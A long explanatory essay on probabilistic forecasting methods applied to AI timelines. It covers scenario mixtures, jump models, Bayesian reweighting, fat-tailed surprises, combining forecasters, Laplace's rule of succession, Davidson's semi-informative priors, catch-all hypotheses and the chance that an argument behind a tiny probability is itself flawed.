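One way to set the weights is to look at how often the pace of AI progress has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. That is one large change of pace in about four years of data. If such changes happened at random at that rate, there would be a 39% chance of another within two years. A single event is a very weak basis for a rate, but it suggests that a 15% weight for acceleration is not unreasonably high.

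### A trend with random jumps

Progress can also leap ahead and then return to its old rate. Robert Merton built a model of this kind for share prices in 1976. In his model, the logarithm of the price follows a trend with normally distributed fluctuations, and jumps caused by important news arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year.

Let μ be the yearly trend, σ the standard deviation of the ordinary yearly fluctuations, and m and s the average and standard deviation of the size of a jump. If exactly k jumps happen in T years, the total change is normal, with

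mean μT + km and variance σ²T + ks².

The number of jumps follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k jumps is e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!. The forecast is therefore a mixture with one scenario for each possible number of jumps.

Suppose a technology's performance doubles once a year on average, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Jumps occur at a rate of 5% a year and add an average of four doublings, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The table shows the chance of at least six doublings within two years, when the trend alone would produce two.

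| Jumps in two years | Weight | Chance of at least six doublings | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 1 in 130 million | Practically 0 |
| One | 9.0% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Two | 0.5% | 99% | 0.4% |

The total is about 5%, and almost all of it depends on the rate and size of the jumps. Each jump in the example is worth only four years of progress, so the rate can be much higher than the 0.1% a year that AI Impacts found for jumps worth more than a century of progress.

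A jump of this kind raises the technology's performance but doesn't change its growth rate. After one average jump, performance stays 16 times as high as the trend predicts. If the growth rate had instead risen from one doubling a year to two, performance would be about 1,000 times the trend's prediction after ten years. So a lasting change in growth rate is usually the greater danger for long forecasts.

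### Changing the weights

New evidence should change the weights according to how likely it was under each scenario. Suppose a result was eight times as likely under acceleration as under the trend, and half as likely under a stall as under the trend. The forecaster multiplies the weight on acceleration by 8 and the weight on a stall by one half, leaves the weight on the trend unchanged, and then rescales all three to add up to 100%.

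| Scenario | Old weight | Relative likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70 | 1 | 70 | 35% |
| Acceleration | 15 | 8 | 120 | 61% |
| Stall | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4% |

If the chance of the milestone within each scenario stays the same, its total probability rises from 7.4% to about 25%. The forecaster has changed only the probabilities assigned to the three scenarios.

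If two years pass without the milestone and no other relevant evidence appears, the weight on the acceleration scenario should fall from 15% to about 10%. It stays above zero because, even under acceleration, the milestone had a 60% chance of not arriving within that time.

A small starting weight can grow quickly. Suppose a forecaster had given acceleration only 1% and the trend 84%, which makes the milestone's probability 2.1%. The same evidence would raise that to 4.9%, and another independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise it to 18%. A scenario with a weight of zero can never rise, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. This is also why forecasters need to leave some weight for scenarios they haven't thought of.

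Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If two articles report the same measurement and the forecaster in the 15% example applies the factor of eight for each, the probability rises to 37% instead of 25%. This is a risk in AI forecasting, where a single report from inside a company can lead dozens of people to revise their forecasts, and each revision can then look like new evidence to everyone else.

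### An outlier or a new regime?

The factor of eight was an assumption, and in practice it depends heavily on the tails of each scenario's distribution. Suppose the trend scenario predicts a benchmark score of 50 and the acceleration scenario predicts 65, each with a core width of five points, and the actual score is 70. If both distributions are normal, that score is about 1,800 times as likely under acceleration. A forecaster who began with weights of 70% on trend and 15% on acceleration should now be almost certain that progress has accelerated.

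If both distributions are instead Student-t with ν = 2, the score is only about 15 times as likely under acceleration as under the trend, and the weight on acceleration rises to roughly 75%. A fat-tailed trend occasionally produces extreme scores, so one such score isn't enough to rule out the trend. A forecaster with thin-tailed scenarios will therefore tend to switch between them too suddenly.

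Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, studied how professionals handle this problem, using 63,601 forecasts of companies' sales growth. They compared each change in the analysts' forecast with the remaining error. Analysts usually reacted too little when they made modest revisions, as sales growth then went further in the same direction, and too much when they made very large ones, as growth then fell back.

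Larsen-Hallock and colleagues explain this with a model in which sales growth has a lasting part, whose shocks are normal, and a temporary part, whose shocks have fat tails. An extreme result most probably comes from the temporary part, so the best forecast after one is close to the old forecast. The analysts seem to use a single rule for all surprises, such as always expecting half of the surprise to last. With such a rule, they revise their forecasts too little after ordinary surprises and too much after extreme ones. The pattern appeared inside and outside the United States and in most industries.

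The right reaction reverses if the lasting shocks, rather than the temporary ones, have fat tails. The table shows how much of a surprise a forecaster should expect to last, assuming both kinds of shock have the same core width. All sizes are multiples of that width, and the fat-tailed shocks follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 2.

| Size of surprise | Both kinds normal | Only temporary shocks fat-tailed | Only lasting shocks fat-tailed |
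|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

For a surprise of 2, the three assumptions lead to similar forecasts. For a surprise of 10, a forecaster should ignore nearly all of it under one assumption and accept nearly all of it under another. The data are the same, so the right forecast depends on what usually causes very large surprises in that field.

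AI has both temporary and lasting jumps. A benchmark score can be misleadingly high because the questions leaked into a model's training data, and that advantage disappears on the next test. Developers don't forget a better training method, so the gain in ability lasts. But a lasting gain in ability doesn't imply a lasting increase in the rate of progress, which most forecasts of AI's future depend on.

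### Mixtures in AI forecasting

The best-known early mixture for AI is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods by weighting six answers based on biology. They ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up (about 10²⁴ operations, weighted at 5%) to all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution (about 10⁴¹ operations, weighted at 10%).

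She gave most of the remaining probability to estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six answers were too low. She converted the mixture into dates by forecasting spending, computer prices and the efficiency of algorithms. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The two extreme answers differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. If the computation available for training grew tenfold every three years, they would correspond to dates 51 years apart. Data on computer prices could do little to settle a disagreement that large, so the weights strongly influenced the forecast.

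The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, now combines methods in a similar way. Its model forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By August 2026 the model had three ways of estimating this, which extrapolate METR's time horizons, company revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each author chose weights for the three methods.

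The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of the uplift method. This version assumes that the extra speed from AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder milestone. The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

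Small changes in the inputs move that date a lot. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. If the uplift was 4 in August, the wait shrinks to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the uplift was 1.04, from a METR experiment that METR considered biased downwards. Starting from 1.04, the wait is 44 months.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the April revision, one of several its writers made to their forecasts during the year. New models had kept up the faster growth in time horizons that began in 2024, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one.

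| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the two forecasters disagreed much less about how early the arrival might be than about how late. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to a date before January 2027 and a 10% chance to a date after April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. They used the same model, so most of the 40-year gap between their later dates must come from their judgments about the inputs and about what the model leaves out.

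### Disputes over the curve

The quality of a mixture depends on the scenarios in it, and forecasters disagree about which curve to extrapolate. Time horizons might double at regular intervals, or each doubling might take less time than the last. METR's 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, reaching a one-year horizon takes 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months if every doubling took four months, but 25 months if the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before.

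Raising the requirement from one year of work to three adds about six months to the slower forecast and two months to the faster one, so the shape of the curve matters more here than the threshold. The shrinking intervals would add up to only 40 months, after which the time horizon would be infinite. A measured time horizon can't be infinite, although the term might fairly describe AI that can do tasks of any length.

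This dispute was one reason the AI Futures Project looked for other methods. The group found it encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates. But all three assume that recent exponential growth will continue, so their agreement is little evidence that it will.

Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reduced the AI Futures Project's approach to eight parameters and got a later date. The forecasts are not directly comparable, because his milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder and he published in February, before most of the year's surprises. But a simple model makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date.

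### The surprise of November 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

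The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

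Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This was a bad miss by the standard of their own forecast distributions. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November.

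They responded partly by filtering the model. It normally simulates many possible futures, each with different inputs, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This is the same as reweighting three scenarios, but with a very large number of them. They then forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, roughly an AI that would make even the best human researchers unnecessary. The median date among the remaining futures was February 2027.

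That date is earlier than the ones their other methods gave. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating surveys of how much AI speeds up staff gave mid-2028. The filtered date was later when they required the simulated acceleration to be only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

The February date warrants caution because when a forecaster filters a model on an outcome it gave a very low probability, only unusual combinations of inputs remain, and nobody had much reason to check them before. The miss may also mean that the model's structure is wrong, in which case reweighting its futures won't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

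The filter also assumes the 1.7 estimate is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the estimate is right, and a 20% chance if progress has accelerated much less. With equal weight on each possibility, the forecast is 50%. In their final forecasts, all the authors thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

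Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the report should not have been such a surprise. Anthropic had estimated six weeks earlier that the speed-up was at least 1.5, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasters, like the sales analysts, may have reacted too little to a series of moderate surprises and then too much to a dramatic one, which would fit both criticisms.

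### One jump, a faster trend or a feedback loop?

Suppose AI used to advance by one unit a year and has just advanced by two. Three explanations of this doubling lead to very different forecasts for the next two years. If it was a single jump, the old rate should return, and AI will advance by two more units. If the new rate is permanent, AI will advance by four. If AI is speeding up its own development so much that the rate keeps doubling every year, it will advance by almost nine. Nearly all the probability of reaching a milestone five units away within two years comes from this feedback scenario.

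Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, could explain the public models' scores alone. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule that out, because they continue along the steeper line. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This made the new slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, which is still a large acceleration but smaller than METR's factor of 1.9. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise.

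It takes time to tell a jump from a faster trend. The new line on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one rose by about 15. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the score of one leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. At those rates, the faster trend would take about half a year to get that far ahead of the old one.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since then, offers an explanation that needs no feedback loop. Around 2024 OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it began training models to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then their progress roughly doubled too. On this account, Anthropic was late to benefit from the same method. The industry had one acceleration, which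 reached two companies at different times.

This matters for the weights because a company can only catch up once, whereas AI's help with research could keep growing. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the current acceleration supports AI's help as the explanation, but METR calls it a guess and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The timing of earlier changes gives nostalgebraist's account some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, which suggests that a new method can speed up progress on some tasks and not others.

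OpenAI's data raise the same problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the company's losses from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

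Nine months at the new rate would bring more than five years of progress at the old one. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of research then arrived all at once. If so, the old rate is too low to use as a baseline, and progress will slow from the new rate. Over the whole period from 2022, the average fall is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate. A forecaster who takes this explanation seriously should give it its own weight instead of choosing between the two lines.

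Even a lasting change in the loss might not mean an equal change in what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

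### Combining people's forecasts

A group of forecasters can also be treated as a mixture, with each person as one scenario. Suppose one forecaster gives a jump a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. The simple average is 20.5%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are 0.0101 and 0.667, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.082, which converts to a probability of 7.6%.

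The average makes sense if one of the two forecasters has the right model of the world and we have no idea which. It then works like the scenarios above, and most of the probability comes from the forecaster who takes the jump seriously. The geometric mean gives more influence to very confident forecasts. If the sceptic had said one in a million instead of 1%, the average would stay at about 20%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.08%. This drop is reasonable if the sceptic knows something decisive, but dangerous if the sceptic is overconfident, as people often are about rare events.

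The two rules also handle new evidence differently. Suppose new evidence is eight times as likely if the jump is coming as if it isn't. The two forecasters should move to 7.5% and 84%. The geometric mean of their new odds gives 40%, the same as updating the old 7.6% directly. The simple average of their new forecasts is 46%, but updating the old average gives 67%. These two figures differ because the evidence also favours the forecaster who originally said 40%, whose weight should rise from 50% to 78%. Treating forecasters as scenarios therefore requires updating their weights as well as their forecasts.

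Averaging has another weakness. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that if several forecasters are each well calibrated but give different probabilities, any weighted average of their forecasts is miscalibrated. The average is too cautious because it doesn't add together what the forecasters separately know.

For example, suppose an event has a 50% base rate, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both give it 80%. The average is 80%, but events like this happen 94% of the time, because each forecaster's evidence strengthens the other's. Ranjan and Gneiting therefore recommend using past results to decide how far to move the average towards 0% or 100%.

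The right probability for a rare event can be much higher than anyone's forecast. Suppose a jump has a 1% base rate, and two people with independent evidence each raise that to 5%. Their combined evidence justifies 22%, but the average and the geometric mean of their forecasts are both 5%. If they had both read the same report, 5% would be correct. So before combining forecasts of a surprise, it helps to ask what each person knows that the others don't, particularly when some of them work inside AI companies.

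These results are weaker support for sharpening an average when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because averaging then adds some of the width that their own forecasts lack. On the LEAP panel, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation. The variance of a mixture is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance of their centres, so the panel's combined standard deviation would be about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. If both distributions were normal, a result at least three of the expert's standard deviations above the centre would have a 0.13% chance under the expert's forecast and a 1.7% chance under the panel's.

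You can't tell from an average which of these sources a small probability comes from. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the highest level, an impact comparable to the rise of humans. That could mean that nearly everyone thinks the chance is about 11%, or that a few people are almost sure of it and the rest dismiss it. If those few have better information, their reasons are more useful than the average.

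## What probability should an event without precedent get?

An event that has never happened should usually get a probability above zero, but a forecaster can't work out how far above from the record alone. The best-known formula gives human-level AI a 7% to 43% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036, depending on when the forecaster starts counting. People also give too little probability to possibilities they haven't listed. When a stated probability is very low, the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong often matters more than the number.

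### Counting failures

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for events that have never happened. After n trials without a success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(n + 2).

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Each failure makes high values of p less plausible. After n failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is 1/(n + 2). The result is the same as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began.

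Norton, a philosopher of science, recounts that Laplace expressed his answer as a wager. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or about 1.8 million days, which makes the odds of another sunrise about 1.8 million to one. According to *Rule of succession*, an encyclopaedia article, Laplace thought the odds were far greater for anyone who understood why the sun rises. He meant the formula for people who know only how many times the sun has risen.

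To forecast further ahead, we can multiply the chances of failure in each of the next m trials. The chance of at least one success is then m/(n + m + 1). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so by the end of 2020 they had failed to build AGI for 64 years. The chance of success in the following 16 years was therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

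That figure depends heavily on the starting date. If counting starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, there are 20 failures and the chance rises to 43%. If it starts in 1800, with the industrial revolution, the chance falls to 7%.

The length of a trial matters most when there have been few failures. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever its length. With one-year trials, the rule would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years of research, compared with 83% for two-year trials and 99% for one-month trials. In a discussion of Davidson's work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a commenter showed that switching from one-year to one-day trials hardly changes the forecast for 2036. Davidson agreed, but said something must be wrong with a rule that makes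 such strange early predictions.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggest a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. If an event hasn't happened in n years, their version gives it a chance of m/(n + m) of happening over the next m years, however finely we divide the time. The formula doesn't work at the very beginning, when n is zero, because it makes the event certain.

Counting effort instead of time makes a bigger difference. Applied to calendar years, Laplace's rule gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026, after 166 years without a proof. Applied to serious attempts, it would have given a higher figure if AI systems made many more attempts that year than mathematicians had made in a typical earlier year.

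Laplace's rule also assumes that success is possible. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* discusses an alternative from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that allows for the event being impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with an even chance that the event can never happen, and otherwise follows Laplace. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2)². For AGI in 2021, after 64 failures, that is about 1 in 4,400, compared with 1 in 66 under Laplace's rule. The difference comes entirely from the prior assumptions, since both figures use the same 64 failures.

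### Davidson's priors for AGI

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the assumptions he thought were unreasonable. A forecaster using his framework has to choose four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds;
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the forecast;
- the date when counting starts;
- what counts as a trial.

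Laplace's rule corresponds to a first-trial probability of one half and one virtual success. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The low first-trial probability also makes the starting date matter less. Starting in 2000 raises the forecast only to 4.8%, because 64 years of failure are unsurprising if success was likely to take centuries.

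The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000; conservatively 1 in 300; optimistically 1 in 50 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
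| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He thought the top row was the most relevant. It is based on 11 major advances that took a median of 75 years, but all 11 were successes, so he adjusted the conservative estimate to allow for projects that failed. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate.

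The row about technologies under development in 2020 is a useful check on any method of this kind, because a probability that looks modest for one technology can be absurd when a forecaster applies it to every similar one. If scientists were working on ten transformative technologies, each after 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule would predict about two successes by 2036. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 would predict 0.4, which is much easier to believe.

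Davidson then tried two other definitions of a trial, a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would take place by 2036 than if research had grown at a typical rate. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start |
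|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his final estimate, he gave each definition a starting weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to reflect that no one had developed AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036, and 5% to 35% by 2100.

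If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, a lower initial estimate of its chances can lead to a higher estimate after years of failure. In the same online discussion, Davidson considered a forecaster who starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. That rule makes early success so likely that 64 years of failure push the chance of impossibility above 90%, leaving less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. If the forecaster instead starts with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

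### Objections to the framework

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the framework, argued that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson accepts that it is unrealistic to assume independent trials with a constant chance of success, but argues that this assumption affects his results far less than the framework's inputs do.

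He tested this by supposing that AGI needs several separate achievements. The chance of success then starts very low and rises over the first decades, which is more realistic than a chance that is highest in 1957. He held the probability of success in the first 100 years at about 25%, and the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. This is reassuring, but his model didn't include how many achievements remained.

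A forecaster might also count the failures twice. The commenter who compared days with years pointed out that we may consider AGI "highly ambitious" partly because nobody has built it. If so, a low first-trial probability already reflects the failures, and the forecaster shouldn't lower it again because of them. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he accepted that hindsight may have made his range too low.

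The framework's most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI already was and how fast it was improving, because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could update. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026 it made them too low. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the central calendar-year version will give it a 2.6% chance by 2036, less than the 4.2% it gave in 2021. The forecast falls because six more years will have passed without AGI, and the framework does not account for the enormous progress AI made in those years.

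### Possibilities missing from the list

Davidson knew which event he was forecasting, but many surprises come from causes that nobody has listed. Experiments suggest that people underestimate how likely unlisted causes are.

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In one experiment they showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the seven branches.

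Another group of mechanics saw the diagram with three of the main branches removed. They should have moved all the cases from those branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that number. Suppose mechanics who see the full diagram assign 36 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems". Without the three branches, "all other problems" should get 44 cases, but a typical mechanic would give it about 26 and spread the other 18 over the causes still shown.

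*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased in this way but still failed to adjust completely. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons for the bias: people may not think of causes the diagram doesn't show, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew it included everything important.

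Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Tversky and Koehler built a general account of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They found that people give an event a higher probability when a question spells out the ways it could happen. For example, people attribute a larger share of deaths to "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

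People might be treating the extra detail as a hint from the researcher. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each person to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's telephone number. The digit was obviously arbitrary, yet the average estimates for each digit added up to more than 100%.

Tversky and Koehler found the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Their theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them should add up to 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some totals above 100% and some below.

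A forecaster who lists ten ways that AI could surprise us may therefore give those ten too much probability and everything else too little. Spelling out cases helps when people have neglected them, as the mechanics did, but it can push the total too high, as in the telephone experiment. One remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100% and base the share for "something else" on experience. If 4 of the last 20 outcomes a forecaster tried to predict came from causes that weren't on the list, 20% is a reasonable starting point.

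### Why Bayes' rule can't update "something else"

The catch-all hypothesis is philosophers' term for the possibility that none of the listed explanations is true. It is hard to give this hypothesis a starting probability, and even harder to update it. Bayes' rule, the standard method for taking account of new evidence, requires knowing how likely the evidence was under each explanation, and nobody can calculate that for "something else" without saying what it is.

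Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a list of scenarios and 10% to the catch-all. A benchmark result then arrives that had a 2% chance under the listed scenarios taken together. The new probability of the catch-all depends on how likely the result was under the catch-all, which the forecaster has to guess.

| Guessed chance of the result under the catch-all | New probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
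| 0.2% | 1% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 100% | 85% |

The forecaster can still compare the listed scenarios with each other, because the guess about the catch-all affects them all equally. If the result was three times as likely under one scenario as under another, the ratio of the first's probability to the second's triples, whatever the guess. But the new probabilities of the listed scenarios are reliable only assuming one of them is true.

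A result that is very unlikely under every listed scenario suggests that the list may be incomplete. The best response is often to look for a new scenario that would have made the result likely. Because anyone can invent an explanation that fits a result perfectly after seeing it, the new scenario should start with only a modest share of the catch-all's old probability. Otherwise, a good fit could make it look almost certain.

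### When the argument may be wrong

The catch-all hypothesis is about the world, but a forecaster's reasoning can also fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

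Take the 0.05% that Claude gave to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Suppose there was a 5% chance that its reasoning was unsound, and that in that case the chance of a proof was 10%. The probability becomes

0.05% × 95% + 10% × 5% = 0.55%.

That is eleven times the original figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning was wrong. The same correction hardly affects a moderate forecast. If Claude had said 30%, the result would have been 29%.

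Ord and colleagues wrote about catastrophes, where estimates can be far lower. A report might estimate the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the true risk is just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this argument to a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, even though no one can be nearly that sure of having made no mistake.

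Ord and colleagues collected some evidence on how often arguments are unsound, though the rate is hard to estimate. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with flaws is higher. Another study checked papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of these errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, but forecasts of AI rest on much less secure reasoning than a typical physics calculation, so 5% seems low, if anything.

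Ord and colleagues suggest estimating this chance by asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. If a forecaster is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model and 99% sure of the calculations, the argument has a 93% chance of being sound. The calculations deserve their own check. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

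Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate a risk as understate it. But when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument raises it. Doubt should likewise lower a probability close to 100%.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the doubt, though another objection is that no amount of checking can remove it completely. If two arguments both give 0.05%, and each has a separate 5% chance of being unsound, there is a 0.25% chance that both are. If the event still has a 10% probability in that case, its overall probability falls from 0.55% to 0.075%. A second argument that shares an assumption with the first reduces the doubt much less.

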